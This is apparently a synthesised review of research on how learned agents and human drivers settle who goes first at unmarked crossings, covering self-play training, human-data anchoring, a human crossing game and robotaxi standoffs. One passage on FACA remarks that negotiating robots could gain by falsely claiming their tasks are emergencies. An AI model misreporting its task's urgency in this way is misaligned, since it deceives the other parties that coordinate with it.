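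On a simulated figure-eight road, traffic was slow when every driver followed a right-of-way rule similar to a stop sign. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues found that a single automated vehicle could improve traffic by exploiting how the simulated drivers follow the car in front to create more efficient spacing. When automated vehicles replaced the simulated drivers, they learned to weave through the crossing. Robohub describes two ideal solutions for such a road: the cars can form a snaking line, or the two directions can take turns.

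The snaking line is an emergent behaviour but not a priority convention, because it lets the cars avoid the crossing game. If each loop of the figure eight is 100 metres long, for example, a car that leaves the crossing returns to it 100 metres later, on the other road. When all the cars travel in a line shorter than 100 metres, the last one clears the crossing before the first one comes back, so nobody has to yield. A slow leader is enough to create such a line, because the other cars bunch up behind it.

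In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) trained vehicles at simple crossings where all traffic goes straight. The vehicles learned to coordinate much as if a traffic light were controlling them, although the reward was not shaped to encourage this. Taking turns in this way requires some vehicles to yield. Traffic flow was close to the best possible when the policy controlled between a third and a half of the vehicles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles*, describe the reward as the number of vehicles that leave the network minus the number of collisions. This reward doesn't specify which direction should go first, so the order counts as emergent.

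Wang and colleagues simulated a harder case, using traffic counts to rebuild real intersections in Colorado Springs and switching off the traffic lights. The four intersections used for training each had 16 to 21 incoming lanes. Within 30 metres of an intersection, each robot vehicle chooses between "stop" and "go". It receives the queue length and average waiting time for eight streams of traffic, along with a map of which parts of the intersection are occupied. Robot vehicles share this information by radio.

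A robot vehicle that stops at an intersection entrance also holds back every car behind it, so a few robot vehicles can have a large influence on traffic. At one intersection, traffic with 5% robot vehicles stayed free of congestion at 700 vehicles per hour, whereas traffic without lights or robot vehicles began to jam at 200. When at least 70% of vehicles were robots, average waiting times at all four training intersections were shorter than with the city's traffic lights.

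The order of passing in this system is mostly designed. The reward depends on $w$, the average waiting time in the vehicle's own direction divided by 200 seconds. Going earns $w$, stopping earns $-w$, and a conflict with another vehicle costs 1. If later rewards are ignored, going into a conflict is better than stopping when

$$w - 1 > -w, \quad \text{so} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which corresponds to an average wait of 100 seconds. As in Mashayekhi and colleagues' simulation, a long enough wait makes yielding unattractive.

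A hand-written rule then prevents these choices from causing crashes. A robot vehicle may not enter while a vehicle on a conflicting path is inside the intersection. If several robot vehicles on conflicting paths choose "go" at the same time, only the one with the highest average of waiting time and queue length may enter. Wang and colleagues tried three learning algorithms without this rule, and none reduced waiting times.

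The vehicles did learn to avoid most conflicts themselves. When all of them were robot vehicles, fewer than 3% of their decisions conflicted. But the rule settled every tie during training, so they may have learned to anticipate it. Yan and Wu's simpler crossings therefore provide better evidence of emergent coordination. Yan and Wu's method performed poorly at the Colorado intersections, although Wang and colleagues had to adapt it for the comparison.

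Neither system tests how people would respond. Wang and colleagues simulate human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model, and they note that real drivers could change lanes to get around a stopped robot vehicle.

### Cars left waiting on quiet roads

A policy that moves traffic efficiently can leave a few drivers waiting a very long time. Wang and colleagues' tie-break gives a vehicle a lower score when its queue is short, so a car alone on a side road must wait longer to win a tie than a car at the head of a long queue.

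Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured this problem on a network of 18 intersections in the same city. They define starvation as a period in which the average wait on some approach stays above 60 seconds, and report the longest such period within a 500-second window. Under Wang and colleagues' method, the longest starvation lasted 374.8 seconds with 90% robot vehicles and 269.9 seconds with 60%, so adding robot vehicles did not reliably help the drivers who waited longest.

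Islam and Li added two penalties to the reward. The first was for unequal queues and equaled the variance of the queue lengths on the eight approaches. The second was for going when vehicles on conflicting paths were about to enter. Each vehicle also received a measure of that danger as an input. With 90% robot vehicles, the longest starvation fell to 139.5 seconds. It fell to 69.7 seconds when they also routed robot vehicles towards intersections that had too few of them.

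Even before the new routing was added, average waiting time was also about a third lower than with Wang and colleagues' method at the same share of robot vehicles. In this simulation, protecting the drivers who wait longest did not slow traffic overall.

Islam and Li attribute the fairer result to the queue penalty, but the penalty may not fully explain it. Suppose seven approaches have five waiting cars each and a quiet one has a single car. Letting the lone car go raises the variance in queue length from 1.75 to 2.73, because the quiet approach is now further from the average. Letting a car go from one of the long queues lowers the variance. The penalty therefore discourages letting cars go from a quiet road until its queue is longer than average. The danger signal may have done more to reduce starvation by preventing blockages, but Islam and Li did not test the two changes separately.

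### Priorities computed by design

Other systems assign priorities instead of letting an order of passing emerge. *SRL-ORCA* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives every robot a priority level as part of its observations. Low-priority robots must avoid high-priority ones, as ordinary traffic gives way to an ambulance.

In *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025), when two robots predict a collision with each other, each uses a language model to exchange messages about how urgent its task is, until they agree on which has priority. In the paper's example, a robot carrying medical equipment gives way to one that is carrying a patient and is closer to the hospital.

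The agreed priorities then enter a formula that treats every other robot as a source of repulsion. Let $\rho_i$ be the priority of robot $i$, $d$ its distance from robot $j$, and $\kappa$ and $\varphi$ positive constants. Robot $j$ pushes robot $i$ with a force of

$$\frac{\rho_j}{\rho_i}\,\kappa\, e^{-\varphi d^2}.$$

If $i$ has priority 4 and $j$ has priority 2, the push on $j$ is four times as strong as the push on $i$, so $j$ swerves while $i$ stays close to its path. (The printed formula has the ratio upside down, but Singh and Chandra's explanation shows what they intended.) The formula also turns every push by 90 degrees in the same direction, so robots that meet head-on circle one another as if at a roundabout instead of stopping face to face. This builds in the choice of which side to take, which Chen and colleagues' agents had to learn.

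With the language model, the robots reached their goals in the order of their final priorities in all 100 simulations, even though the priorities changed along the way. They never did so without the model. Chance alone would put four robots in the correct order about four times in 100.

This approach can rank robots by something invisible, such as the urgency of a delivery, whereas a convention without communication needs a visible cue. However, it depends on honesty. Singh and Chandra assume that robots pursue their own goals but report their tasks truthfully. A robot would gain by always describing its task as an emergency, much as an animal can gain by bluffing about its fighting ability.

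### Indirect evidence on priority by speed

No published study appears to test whether speed determines priority among learned agents that move at different speeds. A direct test would record which agent was faster and which passed first in each encounter. None of these simulations reports both, so the evidence is indirect.

Chen and colleagues' crossing results offer the closest evidence on whether speed affects who goes first. When two paths cross, the agents must settle which of them passes in front. Mirroring an encounter swaps left and right but leaves the speeds unchanged, so agents that always let the faster one go first would follow the right-handed pattern in exactly half the cases. The actual split was 68 to 32. By a rough estimate, side of approach decided at least 36% of the crossings. Speed, size, distance from the crossing point or some mixture of these could have decided the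 other 64%, so the results are compatible with speed playing a large role or none.

Sorting the same encounters by speed would narrow this down, but a finding that faster agents go first would need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues discounted future rewards at a rate proportional to an agent's preferred speed. A short delay therefore removes about six times as large a share of the reward for an agent that prefers 1.8 m/s as for one that prefers 0.3 m/s. This gives fast agents a stronger reason to keep going. But the agents can change velocity instantly, so the simulation leaves out the time a real vehicle loses by braking and accelerating, which is the main efficiency argument for letting the faster party go first.

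SHRED has more realistic braking and a wide range of speeds, but its road users' speeds are closely tied to their types. A moving car is almost always faster than a pedestrian, so "faster first" and "cars first" would usually look the same. Encounters between cyclists and slow-moving cars would better distinguish the two rules, because a cyclist at 7 m/s is often faster than a car pulling out of a side road. If the car waited when the cyclist was faster and went first when the cyclist was slower, speed would be a more likely cue than vehicle type.

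## Tests of learned conventions with human partners

People already have conventions for who goes first, and a policy trained only by self-play may learn different ones. The most direct test is to put the policy on the road with many people, but that is slow and risky. Researchers have mostly paired their agents with other trained agents, recordings of human drivers, or people playing a simple computer game.

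### Joining a population that drives on one side

Lerer and Peysakhovich studied the problem with trained agents in place of people. Ten agents move around a grid, and each sees only its own neighbourhood. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and then receives a new goal. It loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. They raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving.

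Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the population 20 times. The agents learned to keep left in some runs and right in the others. When one agent joined nine from a run with the opposite convention, it earned much less than it had in its own group.

They then asked how much an agent must know about a population before joining it. They gave the learner a few observations of the existing drivers, each consisting of a situation and the action a driver took in it. The learner still trained by playing with other learners in simulation, but training now maximised

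$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is its set of observations and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The sum rises when the policy gives a higher probability to what the existing drivers did.

Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer training to the correct convention, which was driving on the right. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver. The agent learned how to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to choose between two conventions.

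The method also worked where agents never learned the convention through self-play alone. In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play learned to collect plants in every run. Agents that also had a moderate number of observations of partners that hunted often learned to hunt. In traffic, observations might likewise help an agent learn an order of passing that it would rarely learn through self-play alone.

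Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the existing population has settled on a stable convention. That was true of their test partners, which were trained agents, but human drivers are less uniform, and some break the convention that others follow.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues applied a similar idea to recordings of real traffic. Their simulator uses nine-second scenes from a Waymo dataset. Each scene contains up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each starts where its real counterpart started and heads for where that counterpart ended up. An agent receives +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no terms for lanes, traffic lights, comfort or yielding.

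Training has two steps. First, a small network learns to imitate human driving from 200 scenes, or 30 minutes in total. It copies only the Waymo car, which an expert was driving by hand. This network, called the anchor, then stays fixed while a new policy learns by self-play. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big].$$

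Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $o$ is an observation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and is zero if they match. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

Suppose the anchor brakes 90% of the time at a crossing and otherwise keeps going. A policy that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.37, while one that brakes 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8. The penalty is therefore small for moderate disagreement but large when a policy almost never does what people usually do.

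Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies with and without the anchor for 20 billion steps each, or about 63 years of driving. They then ran human-replay tests on 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with neither | 96.7% | 96.8% |
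| Collisions among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds and became less violent. The share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 2.0% figure is imprecise because it rests on about one crash, while the 23.3% represents dozens.

The overall success rate, however, hardly changed. The policy with human data hit fewer things but left the road more often. With 30 hours of data instead of 30 minutes, the success rate rose to 97.6%.

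Training on human data also made the cars slower. Cars trained without it finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for cars trained with it. The cars trained without human data mostly took the same path as the human driver, but much faster. Their average distance from the human driver's position at the same moment was 13.3 metres along the route but only 2.4 metres to the side.

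Much of this hurry probably comes from how training discounts later rewards. Each tenth of a second reduces the value of arriving by 1%, so arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. Gigaflow's discount over the same time is about 30 times smaller. A learned driver that loses this much by waiting will squeeze through gaps that people don't take, even if it follows the same order of passing as people.

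Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policies trained with human data kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. They based this on videos and did not count who yielded. The results are therefore good evidence that plain self-play produced an unusual driving style, but weaker evidence that it produced an unusual priority convention.

Human data alone did not work well either. A policy trained only to imitate 30 minutes of human driving caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Training on the full dataset, about 52 days of driving, lowered this to 1.6%, still more than twice the rate of self-play with 30 minutes of human data. The full-dataset policy also collided in 6.1% of cases when it controlled every car.

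### Using a large model of human driving as a guide

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, had already tied self-play to a much stronger imitation of human driving. Their reference model learned from Waymo's recordings and sees the whole scene, whereas each self-play agent sees only its surroundings. It guides training in two ways. Agents earn a reward of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions that the reference model considers likely, and they pay a penalty based on the divergence

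$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The order of the two distributions is the reverse of that in Cornelisse and colleagues' formula. SPACER's penalty is largest when the policy often does something people rarely do, while the penalty in the later study is largest when the policy almost never does something people often do.

After a billion steps, SPACER scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Nearly all of the improvement over self-play came from the divergence penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to the task reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding only the reward for likely actions lowered realism to 0.69. Chang and colleagues suggest that the reward for likely actions helps little because people do many different things in the same situation.

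The quality of the reference model mattered surprisingly little. A small one that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same pattern. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data and didn't improve with more. Both results fit Lerer and Peysakhovich's idea that policies learn most of their skill through self-play, and that human data mainly determines which workable way of driving they adopt.

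But SPACER's main experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference model. Only the vehicles learned during training, while pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, so the vehicles could also have picked up human habits from those recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues, who point this out, avoided the problem by having the policy control every road user during training.

Realism scores are also an imperfect measure of conventions. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated driver went straight. Both choices were legal and safe, but the simulated driver scored low for differing from the recording. A policy could likewise score lower for yielding if the recorded driver did not yield.

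### What recorded drivers cannot reveal

Human-replay tests use real human behaviour, but that behaviour was recorded earlier and does not adapt to the policy being tested. Suppose a driver slowed down to let the Waymo car through a narrow gap. In the replay, a policy controls the Waymo car and makes it wait. The recorded driver still slows down, then drives on at the recorded moment. If the Waymo car has started to move by then, the two may collide, although a real driver would have seen the car and stopped.

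Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. A policy that pushes into a gap may succeed because the recorded driver happened to be slowing down for another reason. Replay doesn't show whether people would have braked for it, refused to give way or started to avoid it. It also can't produce a standoff in which both parties wait for each other, because the recorded party always moves at its recorded time.

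*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed traffic with simulated traffic that reacts, and found that replay inflates the total number of collisions but undercounts those that the tested car causes. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) also found many collisions when a car departed from its recorded path and the others did not respond. Learned traffic models greatly reduced these collisions, but the most realistic models were not always the best at reacting.

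Researchers try to count only the collisions that the tested car caused. Cornelisse and colleagues blame the tested car if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. This rule rightly excuses a car that is hit from behind, but it also excuses one that fails to yield in one of the most common ways, by pulling out in front of traffic and getting hit in the side.

That weakness affects the main result. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6% without human data and 1.3% with 30 minutes of it. The slower policy may have spent longer on the road, where replayed cars could run into it, or it may sometimes have pulled out when it should have waited. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the margins of error are wide.

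Policies trained directly against recordings caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of human-replay tests, a lower rate than any of the self-play policies. The rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, because they had adapted to traffic that never responds to them.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and can brake. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replay, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among the cars that could brake. Part of the benefit in replay may therefore come from being more careful around vehicles that will not stop. Such care is useful on real roads, where some drivers aren't paying attention, but it is different from knowing who should go first.

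Chang and colleagues proposed using SPACER's agents instead of recordings as test traffic, and scored 38 driving programs in both. The scores from SPACER's traffic agreed less with those from recorded traffic than scores from traffic controlled by an imitation model did. Chang and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a sign that SPACER's agents react more. It could also mean that the scores are noisier, and only a comparison with human drivers would settle which traffic gives the better ranking.

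### People at a simulated crossing

Live participants can react, hesitate and change their minds. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) argues that driving software needs to be tested with them and offers a lightweight simulator for doing so. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far, in which 96 people played a crossing game, with 3,456 recorded encounters between them.

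One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their straight paths cross at one conflict point, and each can only speed up, slow down or hold speed. The vehicle starts twice as far away as the pedestrian and moves twice as fast, so in a balanced trial both would reach the conflict point together. Players start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. In a collision both lose all their points, and then the vehicle's player receives −100 and the pedestrian's player −150.

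This is the crossing game from earlier, except that the players can keep adjusting. A player who holds speed and crosses first scores 100, while one who brakes for one second and crosses after the other scores 33, far better than a collision. Participants came in groups of three and did not know who their partner was in any trial. A rule-based program played with whichever participant was left without a human partner, which made it harder for players to form habits with a particular partner.

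Yang and colleagues compared encounters that earned high combined scores with those that went badly, and identified three principles.

- Outcome predictability: in good encounters, it soon becomes clear who will go first.
- Value alignment: one player presses ahead while the other gives way, instead of both doing the same thing.
- Advantage awareness: the player in the better position usually goes first.

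They measured predictability with a network that estimates the probabilities of three outcomes, namely pedestrian first, vehicle first and collision. The uncertainty at any moment is the entropy

$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Adding this up over an encounter gives a total, and a total of 5.27 separated the best encounters from the rest. That is equivalent to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty in an encounter that lasts about six.

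The measure of value alignment was an angle for each player, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), based on how fast the two players were moving. In good encounters the two angles soon added up to about 90°. This largely follows from what yielding is, since the angles will add up to about 90° when one player goes and the other slows down.

Of predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness, only advantage awareness supplies a cue for who should go first, so it comes closest to a priority convention. A population in which the player at a disadvantage always went first could still satisfy the other two.

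### Who went first

Yang and colleagues varied the players' starting positions and speeds, and both affected the order of passing. Position had the stronger effect, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.18 for speed on a scale from 0 (no association with the outcome) to 1 (complete association).

If both players held their starting speeds, the speed advantage would bring a pedestrian to the conflict point 4.2 seconds before the vehicle, and the position advantage only 1.3 seconds before. But players can change speed quickly, and if both accelerate as hard as they can, the speed advantage shrinks to 0.2 seconds and the position advantage to about 0.7. The players' behaviour fits the second calculation better. They seem to have given less weight to the speed advantage, which the other player could almost cancel with a brief press of a key.

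The vehicle was also more likely to go first, even when the starting conditions were balanced. Yang and colleagues link this to the pedestrian's heavier collision penalty. It could also come from participants' habits on real streets, where people often let cars pass, or from a convention that the faster party goes first, since the vehicle always started faster (2.4 to 3.6 m/s, against 1.2 to 1.8 m/s for the pedestrian). Swapping the penalties while keeping the speeds would help to separate these explanations.

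A speed advantage in this experiment can thus mean either moving faster than the other road user or moving fast for a pedestrian. Moving fast for a pedestrian helped the pedestrian go first, although the vehicle was still moving faster. The players did not follow a rule based only on absolute speed, which would have sent the vehicle first every time. Any effect of absolute speed was a tendency that a head start could outweigh.

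### Artificial players with human partners

Yang and colleagues then asked whether artificial players could coordinate with people. They began with five large language models. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, they took over from a human player at selected moments while the other player's recorded movements continued. Each replay lasted two seconds, and this short duration limited the problems of using recorded movements.

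For the live test, they trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one language model under four sets of instructions. In the baseline set, they described the game and told the model to maximise its own score. In another, they told it to predict its partner's behaviour before deciding, and in a third, to give more weight to avoiding collisions than to crossing first. In the last, they explained the three principles. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 rounds, 18 with each version. The participants believed the arrangement was the same as in the first experiment, but every partner was artificial.

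Pairs that included the version with the three principles scored nearly four times as much in total as pairs with the baseline version, and 43% more than pairs of humans in the first experiment. The human partners averaged 68 points, their best result with any version. But pairs with the three-principle version scored only 12% more than pairs with the collision-averse version, so the collision-averse pairs must have scored about 28% more than pairs of humans. Much of the improvement over human play may therefore come from avoiding collisions, which carry a large penalty in this game.

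These players followed rules that the researchers had extracted from human behaviour and written into the instructions, including advice to the vehicle to be more assertive and to the pedestrian to be more cautious. The test shows that a machine can coordinate well with people once it has such rules, but not that a learning agent would discover them.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues addressed that question without human partners. They trained one agent with rewards only for its own results in the game, and a second with additional rewards for following the three principles. The predicted probability of a collision stayed at about 15% for the first agent and fell to about 5% for the second. In matches against other artificial players, the first agent scored fairly well but left its partners with lower scores.

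Yang and colleagues conclude that task rewards alone are not enough to produce this kind of coordination, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Both agents trained against a fixed set of partners that could not adapt to them, rather than by self-play. Training lasted 256,000 decisions, compared with 20 billion steps for Cornelisse and colleagues' policies. The agent with extra rewards also had twice the penalty for a likely collision, so the principles may not account for the whole difference.

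### Foreign conventions or too little variety

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that self-play needs human data because the conventions it finds work but are unfamiliar to people. Gigaflow's strong results without human data suggest instead that varied training and well-chosen rewards can produce driving compatible with people.

The variety of training scenes matters. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated their training with different numbers of scenes and measured at-fault collisions in human replay on the 200 hardest test scenes.

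| Training scenes | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

A policy trained on ten scenes fails mostly because it drives poorly in other scenes, whatever convention it follows. Training on 10,000 scenes instead of 10 removed about nine tenths of the collisions without any human driving to imitate. Adding more scenes after that did not help, but adding human data cut the remaining collisions by nearly half. These remaining collisions are the best evidence in these studies that the policy follows conventions foreign to human drivers, although its tendency to drive hurriedly could also explain many of them.

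The table covers variety in places but not in training partners. The policy always trained with current copies of itself, which had the same reward and lacked the variety of Gigaflow's agents. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding Gigaflow's "blind" agents in future work. Research on cooperative games outside driving gives some support to both kinds of variety. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that practising many different tasks with the same partner can help an agent work with new partners. Combining varied tasks with varied partners is harder, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt did not perform well with standard models.

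Training with many kinds of partner can help an agent even if it doesn't teach the human convention. The agent may learn to watch what each partner is doing and respond, which works with several conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) recommends training agents for this, because people often settle on conventions through context and past encounters, even when a more obvious solution exists. However, an agent may rely on its partner to adapt. The Tartu team's *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists over-reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons the team's policies fell short of Gigaflow's.

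Whether an agent needs human data probably depends on the convention. It can't learn which side people drive on from any amount of practice on symmetrical, unmarked roads, so it needs either human data or a map that shows the correct side. For pace and caution, a reward that penalizes waiting less heavily might achieve much of what human data did.

Who goes first at an unmarked crossing falls between these cases. Yang and colleagues' players usually let the better-placed party go first, and self-play agents could plausibly learn to do the same because it saves time. The study's nine combinations of starting position and speed would be a fair test of this, but none of these studies compared the passing order of self-play agents with that of people in the same encounters.

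## What has been observed on real streets

Human drivers follow informal rules of priority, some of which contradict the law. Björklund (2005), in *Driver Interaction*, concluded that drivers rely on road design and each other's behaviour as well as the formal rules, and that their yielding strategies differ. In related work by Björklund and Åberg, drivers said they yielded more often to someone who kept a steady speed than to someone who slowed down. These findings rest largely on drivers' own reports, so observations at real intersections are a useful check.

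### Two crossroads in Belgium

De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues watched two residential crossroads for 30 hours each in late 2011 (*Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*). At one, yield signs gave the main road priority. The other had no signs, so the law required drivers to yield to vehicles from the right. Its two roads had the same width and speed limit, but one carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. Drivers broke the priority rule in 8% of encounters at the signed crossroads and 27% at the unsigned one.

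The published totals for the unsigned crossroads imply the following breakdown.

| | Busier-road driver went first | Quieter-road driver went first |
|---|---|---|
| **Law favoured the busier-road driver** | 78 | 8 |
| **Law favoured the quieter-road driver** | 46 | 69 |

Drivers from the quieter road lost their legal priority in 40% of encounters, compared with 9% for drivers from the busier road. The quieter road's drivers reached the junction first in 90 encounters, against 58 for the busier road's drivers, but the busier road's drivers went first 62% of the time.

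De Ceunynck and colleagues conclude that people treated the busier road as an unofficial main road. They suggest that drivers who know the junction rarely meet anyone from the side road and so stop expecting to. In more than half of the encounters, the driver on the busier road looked neither left nor right. In a simulation by Mashayekhi and colleagues, cars also came to give the busier road priority, but there was no law in the simulation for this to violate.

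Legal priority still correctly predicted which driver would pass first in 73% of encounters, compared with 62% for traffic volume. Drivers were more likely to take priority illegally if they reached the junction first.

Speed could explain part of the pattern. Cars on the busier road approached significantly faster, so "faster first" and "busier road first" would often give the same result. The observers did not record individual speeds, but they did record whether each driver held speed, slowed or stopped. Drivers who lacked priority but held their speed were more likely to go first. This is weak evidence that holding speed acts as a cue, because a driver who has already decided to go has no reason to slow down.

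Clearer priority may not make a junction much safer. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite an overview of 14 studies in which replacing the right-hand rule with a signed main road reduced injury crashes by about 3%, which is too small a change to distinguish from no effect. Drivers on a signed main road tend to go faster because they expect others to yield. Trusting a cue had a similar drawback in the crossing game.

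### Speed as a cue among human drivers

The most direct street evidence on speed comes from Kunming, China. *Logit-Based Analysis of Drivers' Crossing Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections in China* (2015) used video of 305 encounters between cars that were both going straight. The difference between the two cars' speeds influenced drivers' decisions to go or yield more than any other factor. Drivers from the right decided 1.3 seconds before the crossing point, and most drivers from the left decided 1.1 seconds before it. In most such encounters in China, neither driver stops completely.

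The finding that speed mattered most does not show that the faster car went first. Also, a driver who intends to yield has probably begun to slow down by this late in an encounter, so the decision to yield may have caused the speed difference. Speeds from several seconds earlier, before either driver had reacted to the other, would be a better test of whether speed determines priority.

*Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* reports preliminary results from 25 crossings in Sweden. Even where signs and markings required drivers to yield to cyclists, 30% did not, and fewer yielded when cars were travelling faster. Fast drivers lose more time by stopping, and they may also notice cyclists too late.

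In *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection*, by contrast, cyclists crossed before motorists in 177 of 206 encounters. If the cars were generally faster, this would contradict the idea that the faster road user goes first, but a car about to turn can be slower than a cyclist riding past it.

### When the law gives nobody priority

Sometimes the law doesn't determine who goes first. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, studied a case that occurs at T-intersections without signs in Germany and some other countries. Three cars arrive together:

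- The car from the left is going straight on and must yield to the car from the bottom of the T, which is on its right.
- The car from the bottom is turning left and must yield to the car from the right.
- The car from the right is also turning left and must yield to the oncoming car from the left.

Strelau and Deml cite an earlier five-hour observation of an intersection, in which every car had to wait for another in 9% of encounters.

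Researchers showed drivers videos of the situation and asked some of them who had priority. Nobody did, but only 6% of the answers were correct. Most of these drivers thought one of the other cars had priority, usually the one from the right. Across the study, drivers put their own chance of going first at 21% on average. If three drivers each independently went with that probability, nobody would move in 49% of encounters.

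Real drivers can break such a tie by watching how the others move. Earlier research cited by Strelau and Deml found that drivers in this situation communicate mainly by braking and accelerating, rather than with gestures or the horn. At the unsigned crossroads in Belgium, drivers used the horn, headlights or hand gestures in at most nine of 201 encounters.

In *Confident but incomplete*, a follow-up with 31 people in a driving simulator, Strelau and Deml (2026) found that drivers seldom regarded the situation as ambiguous. Many had not looked at one of the other two cars as they approached. Who went first depended on the side of approach and the order of arrival. For example, drivers from the left often went first when the car from the bottom arrived later. Apparently, people can settle on an order without agreeing on the rule or even noticing that the situation is ambiguous.

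### Robotaxi standoffs in Austin

Automated cars from different companies now have to work out which of them yields when they meet. An undated list from the City of Austin, Texas, names six operators that are running, testing or preparing automated vehicles there. If each uses its own software, 15 pairs of systems could meet on the city's streets.

In October 2026, a bystander filmed three robotaxis blocking one another on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. A Waymo met a vehicle from Amazon's Zoox head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab also became involved, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). The bystander said that the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, but that repeated attempts failed to clear the street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) names the same three makes.

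The Chinese report attributes the standoff to the companies' separate algorithms, which cannot negotiate priority with each other. This is plausible, because a rule based on side of approach cannot decide who goes first when two vehicles meet head-on, and separately built systems may not share another cue.

But in the bystander's account, the Cybercab did try to give way, so a simple refusal to yield doesn't explain what happened. On a street that narrow, yielding can mean reversing all the way to a gap, and the other cars must then move up in a workable order. Two systems could agree on who should go first and still get stuck because they handle the manoeuvre differently.

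Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays a Cybercab passenger's account of the second Austin case, in November 2026. The passenger said that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind, leaving the Cybercab no room to reverse. If this account is right, the standoff is weak evidence about who yields when priority is unclear, because the first Waymo should not have been in that lane.

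Cars from a single company can block one another too. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) describes three Waymos stuck nose to nose on a narrow residential street. They may have lacked a way to break the tie, like identical robots that share a network, but the video doesn't show whether this caused the standoff.

A standstill may also have nothing to do with priority. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that did not move at a green light. The cars already had priority under the signal, so they must have remained stopped for some other reason.

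These cases show that standoffs happen, but not how often. Most became public because someone posted a photo or video. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*, also relied on a shared video of a Tesla swerving around an oncoming Waymo. People rarely film two robotaxis passing each other smoothly, so nobody can calculate a rate from such clips.

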